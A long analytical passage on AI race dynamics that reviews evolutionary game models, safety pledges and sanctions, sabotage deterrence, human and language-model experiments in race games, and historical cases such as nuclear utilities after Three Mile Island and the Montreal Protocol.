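More safety research doesn't remove the reason to race. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the three racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, it would be 4%.

Companies can use a pause to speed up safety research. Irving proposes that they move staff from capability research to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. In Gan's model of two countries, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both make a verified commitment to match each other's safety research, because the commitment makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

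## Evolutionary models, and bargains that change the payoffs

In the models so far, firms work out what their rivals will do and plan around it. In evolutionary game theory, developers instead follow simple rules. They compare their earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more, without looking far ahead.

### Near and distant prizes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race between two developers drawn from a larger population. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost of 1 and advances one step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances 1.5 steps. The two also split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may lose everything it has earned in a setback.

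In the paper's model, some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others reciprocate, starting safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round. The table uses the paper's formulas to show average payoffs per round for a prize of 10,000 and a 60% risk of a setback, assuming nobody detects unsafe work.

| Developer | Its rival | Prize 100 rounds away | Prize a million rounds away |
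|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| safe | unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| unsafe | safe | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |
| reciprocating | unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| unsafe | reciprocating | 60.8 | 0.81 |

A strategy tends to spread if it earns more than the alternative in a population split evenly between the two. When the prize is near, unsafe developers in such a population earn 45.9 on average and safe ones 25.8, so unsafe work takes over, although everyone would earn more if all were safe. Reciprocity barely helps, because an unsafe rival is half a step ahead by the time a reciprocator reacts. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the whole prize. Retaliation takes away only some of the rival's market share, which lowers its payoff from 61.0 to 60.8.

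With a distant prize, the market matters far more. An unsafe developer gains by taking customers from a safe rival, and a reciprocator puts a stop to that after one round. Always being safe still loses to unsafe work at this level of risk, but reciprocity wins. (The figure of 2.0 is too generous, because the formula spares reciprocators any setback from their own unsafe rounds. If they ran the same risk as their rivals, they would earn 0.8 and still come out slightly ahead.)

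When the prize is near, safe development spreads only if the risk of a setback is above about 78%, with or without reciprocators. With five developers instead of two, the risk has to be above 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Behavior can change abruptly at the threshold. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a similar race, and at its main setting the evolutionary model predicts 98.0% unsafe play at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) runs the race with human participants.

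This weakens the hope that progress will make rivals careful. If progress brings the prize closer while the risk stays at 60%, developers who had sustained safety by reciprocating stop doing so. In the example, they switch when the prize is about 2,900 rounds away and worth about 3.5 per remaining round, slightly less than the market. The switch depends on the size of the prize relative to current earnings, so growing sales of existing AI could delay it. Occasional exposure doesn't help much in a short race, because losing a round's sales is trivial compared with the prize.

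### Private setbacks and shared disasters

In this model, a setback hits only the developer that took the risk. In a supplementary analysis, Han and colleagues assume it also wipes out a safe rival's earnings. This changes almost nothing when the prize is near, since a safe developer that loses the race earns little anyway. With a distant prize, unsafe work becomes more common. Without monitoring, the risk must exceed 74%, rather than 64%, before the always-safe strategy spreads.

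Sharing the danger doesn't increase the unsafe developer's own loss, but it removes the safe developer's advantage of surviving a disaster. Developers copy whoever does better, so a disaster that ruins everyone gives them no reason to copy the safe ones. Shared risk can therefore discourage safety here, unless developers look ahead.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that the evolutionary approach leaves out strategic choice and assumes that natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. Such selection requires repeated failures and survivors who learn from them, which may be realistic for faulty products but not for a one-time catastrophe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, whereas several advanced AI systems may coexist.

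The original model also lets every developer compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks instead. Giving each developer four neighbours on a grid changes little, but when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe work becomes less common at most levels of risk.

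This is probably because hubs run more races and their neighbours copy them. With the near-prize payoffs above, a hub whose 20 neighbours all copy it earns 1,020 per round if it is safe and 616 if it is unsafe. The effect nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections. When the prize is distant, making the single largest hub permanently safe usually leads the whole population to act safely. But the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network with hubs.

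### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

If self-interest leads to a race, rivals can try to change the payoffs from racing. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but slow themselves down too. Suppose a sanction slows the safe developer from 1 step per round to 0.7, and the unsafe one from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe developer is then faster and wins the prize.

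Even a sanction that stops both sides can work, because it denies the prize to the unsafe developer. But sanctions that are powerful and easy to impose also suppress risk-taking when the risk is low and all developers would gain from speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public.

Safe developers can also reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff. If the giver loses 1.5 steps and the receiver gains 3, rewarders can displace unsafe developers once the risk is above 44%, compared with 78% without rewards. But safe developers that accept help and give none do even better, so rewarders stay rare and unsafe work can return. Rewards avoid over-regulation, which makes them the safer choice when nobody knows the risk. They also speed up development, which is harmless in the model only because it assumes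 safe developers never cause a disaster.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a safety pledge that takes effect only if both developers make it. A rival or an outside institution can punish developers who break the pledge, but not those who refuse to make it. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to pledge, stay safe if the rival pledges too, race if it doesn't, and punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Refusing to pledge then gives a developer no advantage over rivals who use this strategy, because they will race too.

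When risk is low, most developers openly decline to pledge, which avoids over-regulation. But if sanctions are too weak relative to the burden of imposing them, some developers pledge and then cheat. Freedom to opt out is much easier to defend when a setback harms only the developer responsible, because if the danger is shared, a developer that never pledged can still ruin those that did.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

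A leader can also give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states, one of which leads in ordinary AI. Research costs money, brings occasional discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which benefits the state that made it and harms the other.

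Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets tested technology without doing the research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

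The bargain may work only when the gap between leader and laggard is a particular size. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader doesn't fear a race enough to keep sharing. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, provided that the benefits of ordinary AI are neither too small nor too large.

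Paying the laggard in cash is less reliable than sharing technology, because the leader keeps pulling ahead and will eventually have no reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can fail from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. The choice between cash and technology matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

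Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even if the laggard can do research in secret, as long as accidents are likely or damaging enough, or the final prize is distant. If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share something at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to pursue them, and the treaty promised those states access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians dispute whether that was the bargain, and some studies find that civilian assistance makes states more likely to seek weapons. A bigger difficulty for AI is that the laggard has to let its rival win. The leader also continues towards transformative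 AI, so the bargain reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

### A paid matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges joint work between rival AI companies and charges them a fee, which it spends on alignment research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they cause to others. Sharing data or computing power makes both companies' AI more valuable and brings deployment closer, so the fee should equal the extra damage expected as a result.

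The proposal builds on *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which firms may race to deploy AI before it is worth the risk. Suppose AI costs 1 to build, the runner-up gets 10% of its value, a disaster costs each firm 20, and deployment has an 80% chance of being safe. The firms race once AI is worth about 1.6, but its value doesn't justify the risk of deployment until it reaches 6.9. Alignment research can close this gap, but in this example it has to raise the chance of safe deployment to about 99.4%.

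Companies would pay the fee if it cost less than finding suitable partners, negotiating and checking compliance on their own. Two companies that have already met might then deal directly to avoid the fee. The matchmaker can deter this by excluding them from future deals, as diamond dealers do with cheats, but only if those deals are valuable enough.

The fee may be a bigger problem. It rises with the damage a catastrophe would do, so if that damage is large compared with what the companies are worth, the fee exceeds the gain from working together and nobody pays. Kapelko assumes that the gain is comfortably larger than the fee. The plan also fails if more than a certain share of the alignment research it funds makes AI more capable, because arranging more deals then cannot make safety catch up. In a stricter version of the calculation, expanding the plan far enough backfires if any of the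 research has this side effect.

### Sabotage as enforcement

States can also deter a race by threatening to sabotage the AI project of any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting AI models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as one precedent.

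The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing. In the earlier two-firm example, with a 30% risk of disaster, a firm whose rival paused got 1.4 from racing and 1 from pausing. If successful sabotage would cut the payoff from racing to 0.5, a 45% chance of success is enough to make pausing the better choice.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state facing a rival with aligned AGI would be too weak to do so. Sabotage therefore has to come before the rival succeeds. The key assumption, according to *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that some stage of AI progress must be visible to rivals and early enough for them to stop the project before it produces AI smarter than humans.

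*Against racing to AGI* warns that the threat of sabotage could lead to war. If states protect their projects well enough against hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes remain as a deterrent. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage, because a rival with superintelligence might overcome even their nuclear deterrents. That incentive is a good reason to expect such threats, but it gives less reason to expect that they would keep the peace. Faster AI progress makes the threats less reliable, because states have less time to confirm that a rival has crossed the line before deciding whether to attack.

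## Experiments with people and with language models

Most of the models so far assume that rivals weigh danger against gain in a consistent way. Researchers have tested this assumption on people playing for small sums of money, and more recently on language models. People cooperate more when a shared disaster is likely, but not reliably, and a little uncertainty about where the danger begins can stop them from cooperating.

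### A race with private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them and told them each represented a company racing for technological supremacy. As in Han's evolutionary race model, players chose in every round between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far. Each round paid each player 1 unit if both chose the safe step and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe step, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

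The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

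The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance that they would test whether people played more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and whether people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predicted how they raced. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble was not significantly related to how they played.

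The payoffs may explain part of this. The table applies the rules to a race of nine rounds.

| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe: each expects | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe: each expects | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe: the unsafe player expects | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% makes an all-out race ruinous for both players. But it hardly changes the temptation to play unsafe once against a safe rival, because a single unsafe round wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version.

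At a maximum risk of 10%, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This is only weak evidence that people respond to the level of danger. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the version with a 60% maximum risk. The difference in unsafe choices between the two versions is not statistically significant in the regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

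The rival's previous choice mattered more. In the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test this, and the result may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In a regression that accounts for these differences, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

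The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when ahead. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but only a little to the idea that falling behind causes it.

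### Danger that everyone shares

In this race, a setback harmed only the winner who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show whether a danger to everyone makes rivals more careful. Research on climate cooperation comes closer to testing this.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, they all kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

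| Risk if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

At a risk of 10%, students did better on average if nobody paid, so they had no reason to cooperate. At 50%, paying and not paying left them equally well off on average. They had a strong selfish reason to reach the target only at 90%, which is where groups began to succeed. This fits the argument that growing danger makes cooperation rational. But the danger had to be very high, and even then half the groups failed, although failure cost each member an average of €16.

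The 90% version works like a stag hunt. If the others pay their share, paying €20 is much better than risking everything, but if nobody else pays, one student cannot reach €120. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett therefore blames the failures mainly on the rule against talking, and cites a similar experiment that supports this. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, and found that even a very simple form of communication helped.

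Rivals are rarely as equal as Milinski's students. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and compared it with sessions in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Unequal wealth led to an unfair division of the effort. Leading AI companies also differ in how much they can give up, so they might agree that a slowdown is needed and still argue about how much each should sacrifice.

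### Barrett's threshold argument

Barrett shows how an agreement in this game could hold without anyone to enforce it. Suppose all six players agree to pay €20 each, and one of them pulls out. The other five then commit to paying €84 in total, or €16.80 each. The sixth player can pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and face a 90% risk of losing all €40, which also leaves €4 on average. Either way, the player is worse off than with the €20 left from staying in the agreement. This works only if the other five can commit to paying no more than €84.

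The same reasoning applies to any disaster that strikes once a known threshold is crossed, such as a level of greenhouse gases or of fishing. Limiting emissions is usually a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. But if a country's cuts decide whether the world stays on the safe side of the threshold, it saves itself from the disaster by making them. If the loss is large enough compared with the cost, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because restraint by everyone becomes a Nash equilibrium and countries need only coordinate on it.

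If countries don't know how bad the disaster would be, it makes little difference, because they can base their decisions on the average loss. It matters far more when they don't know where the threshold lies. No country can then tell whether its own restraint will be decisive, and each one's effort lowers the probability of disaster only slightly. The countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again, even though they all still fear the disaster.

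### How uncertainty undoes cooperation

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested both predictions on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but every member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, though they could break these pledges.

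Eight out of ten groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150 chips. If nine students bought 15 chips each, the tenth could avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the last 15. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20.

In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all 20 groups suffered the disaster. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. The average group bought fewer than 80 chips, compared with more than 150 when groups knew the threshold.

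Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group gains when a student buys one, but that student loses money.

Uncertainty also affected whether students kept their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more on average, but most bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest they chose their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed because one student fell far short of a pledge.

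Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty people can tolerate. In theory, cooperation is stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

X / (c − b)

where X is each player's loss from the disaster, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what each chip earns its buyer. With a loss of €15, the limit is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

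| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed at almost exactly the point the theory predicted, where an extra chip became worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. Even with a range of 145 to 155, just inside that limit, only four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, though the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping.

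The results for the exact threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012, so the new evidence comes from the three versions in between. The same two researchers ran both studies with students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Tests by other teams would make the dividing line more convincing.

For AI, the results suggest that evidence about where the danger begins may promote cooperation more than further evidence that a disaster would be terrible. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it can cause a catastrophe. If AI companies are in the same position as the groups that faced an uncertain threshold, their leaders could all sincerely fear a disaster, call for ambitious limits and then do too little. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, countries need some other way to enforce restraint, such as trade restrictions.

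But the formula also gives a reason for hope, because the range of uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, buying enough chips to be completely safe would have been stable even if the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. For a company's leaders, dying in a disaster would be a far greater loss than a delay, so a wide range of possible thresholds need not rule out an agreement.

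An AI race also differs from the experiments because a single careless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are, whereas each of the ten students bought only a small part of the group's protection. This makes an agreement more fragile, but it also gives each developer more control over whether the disaster happens. Companies can also watch one another and respond over months or years, while the students made one final choice after announcing their pledges.

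### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by a team including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the race game with private risk. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The models also differed in how they responded to danger, as the rates for people and for five of the models show. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

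| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

All three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, playing unsafe almost all the time at low risk and almost never at high risk. This fits the payoffs, since two players who always play unsafe do slightly better than two who always play safe at a maximum risk of 10%, and far worse at 90%.

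GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human average, but an average can hide large differences in behaviour. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games covered all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It barely predicted the choices of GPT-5 nano, which depended more on who was ahead.

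In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The number of rivals had no consistent effect on either model. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. These figures are therefore a weak test of whether competition makes races more dangerous.

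A short description of the company's executive affected how the models played more than the danger did. Moving it from the most cautious of six levels to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played.

Some models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to be informative. The researchers tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time and updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It played unsafely between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story used to present the game. Stronger models probably understand the game better, but plausible choices don't prove that a model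 understands it.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders may ask AI systems for advice on decisions like these. In one scenario from GT-HARMBENCH, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 such scenarios, generated with GPT-5.1 from a catalogue of AI risks. The models chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 61% of the time. The table gives results for some of the models in the two games that matter most for a race.

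| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like a selfish but trusting player. It usually raced in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt. Several other models passed up cooperation even in the stag hunt, so following their advice could start a race that both sides would rather avoid.

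The benchmark counts cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as correct because it gives the best combined result, but a minister who accepts limits while the rival accelerates gets the worst result. A model that scores well may therefore not give good advice to the person asking. A selfish leader might reject advice to cooperate, or switch to a model that recommends racing. In a stag hunt, cooperative advice serves both sides, as long as each expects the other to follow it.

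The wording of the question also affected the answers. In prisoner's dilemmas and in games of Chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does, adding explicit payoffs to the story made the models about 11 percentage points less likely to choose what was best for both. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who presents a strategic choice as a table of numbers could therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what might happen to people.

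Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that a trusted mediator would privately recommend an action to each side. This raised the share of choices that were best for both from 62% to 93%, far more than the promise of a binding contract did. In games of Chicken, collisions rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, as models that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead themselves. The mediator's success fits the finding in *Racing to Ruin* that rivals can gain from agreeing on who stops first. But the prompts stated that the mediator was trustworthy, while real rivals would first have to agree on a mediator they both trusted.

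These results are much weaker evidence about how human leaders would behave. Nothing was at stake for the models, and changing the wording could reverse their choices. They also mostly played against copies of themselves, which makes it easier for the two sides to make the same choice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of choices that were best for both fell by about six percentage points on average.

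The experiments with people also have limits, because students and online volunteers playing for a few pounds or euros are in a very different position from people running an AI company or a government. Leaders, for example, act on behalf of others. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which 630 students played a version of Milinski's game with a 90% risk, some of them in groups that acted through representatives they had chosen. The students favoured representatives who pressured others into cooperating. Leaders who answer to shareholders or voters may therefore want an agreement and still push their rivals to bear most of the burden.

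## How rivals handled earlier shared dangers

Nuclear utilities, chemical companies and the nuclear superpowers had far more at stake than the players in these experiments. Self-interest led several of them to cooperate, but fear of a shared disaster was rarely enough. It also mattered whether anyone could check on the participants and penalize cheating.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

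On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but it damaged public trust in every American reactor. As Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), other utilities feared that one more accident anywhere could close all their reactors.

Each nuclear utility wanted the others to run safer plants, but had less reason to pay for its own improvements, because much of the benefit went to the rest of the industry. Utilities also didn't reliably pass on warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it, and when the same kind of valve stuck open there, they made the same mistake.

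Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work, questions managers and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face executives whose own plants it endangers.

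A bad grade also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor, if an accident at any plant does more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

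The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stood behind all this. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees found appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and a surprisingly successful transformation afterwards. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the government tightened its rules and enforcement at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the safety culture back to the protesters who had learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants.

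The utilities were also unusually easy to unite. Most had a regional monopoly and charged prices that regulators set, so they had almost nothing to gain from outcompeting one another, and a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose its customers to a careless one.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers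 when its members fail to regulate themselves.

In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets for emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company might comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

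King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms belonged to Responsible Care, and 160 did in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

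Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and didn't improve any faster. In the main comparison, they improved more slowly, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation in relative emissions per year. That difference was statistically significant, but not after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This stricter test uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it may miss a real effect. King and Lenox call the evidence for slower improvement weak, and are more confident that membership didn't help.

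The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were less than 2 points larger. The programme may have shifted public pressure onto companies outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, making them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the easiest cuts.

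Without sanctions, a company could join for the reputation and do little. The programme appealed most to firms with poor performance to hide, and because good and bad performers displayed the same badge, outsiders found it harder to tell them apart. Competition law limited how far the association could punish its members, and no outside inspector checked their reports.

King and Lenox also point out that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, which a trade association can defend without reducing the pollution. Overfishing, in contrast, hurts the fishermen themselves. AI companies could likewise defend their reputation without reducing the danger if they fear a public backlash more than the disaster itself.

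In 2002, the industry's representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had since replaced the programme's old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says successful schemes tend to have pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had all three, while Responsible Care at first had little more than the forum.

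### Why the ozone treaty suited the United States

In 1974, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. This layer screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs.

The United States had a very strong case for doing so. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a memo from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the EPA's projections to estimate that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. These steps would cost at most $13 billion and bring benefits worth about 100 times as much. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, with a much smaller return. The estimate may be too high because it assumed that nobody would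 respond by spending less time in the sun, but it also left out cataracts and non-fatal cancers.

*Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a set of notes written five days later for President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council, called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained even if it had made the cuts alone. The Americans therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change even if every party complied, and the country never joined.

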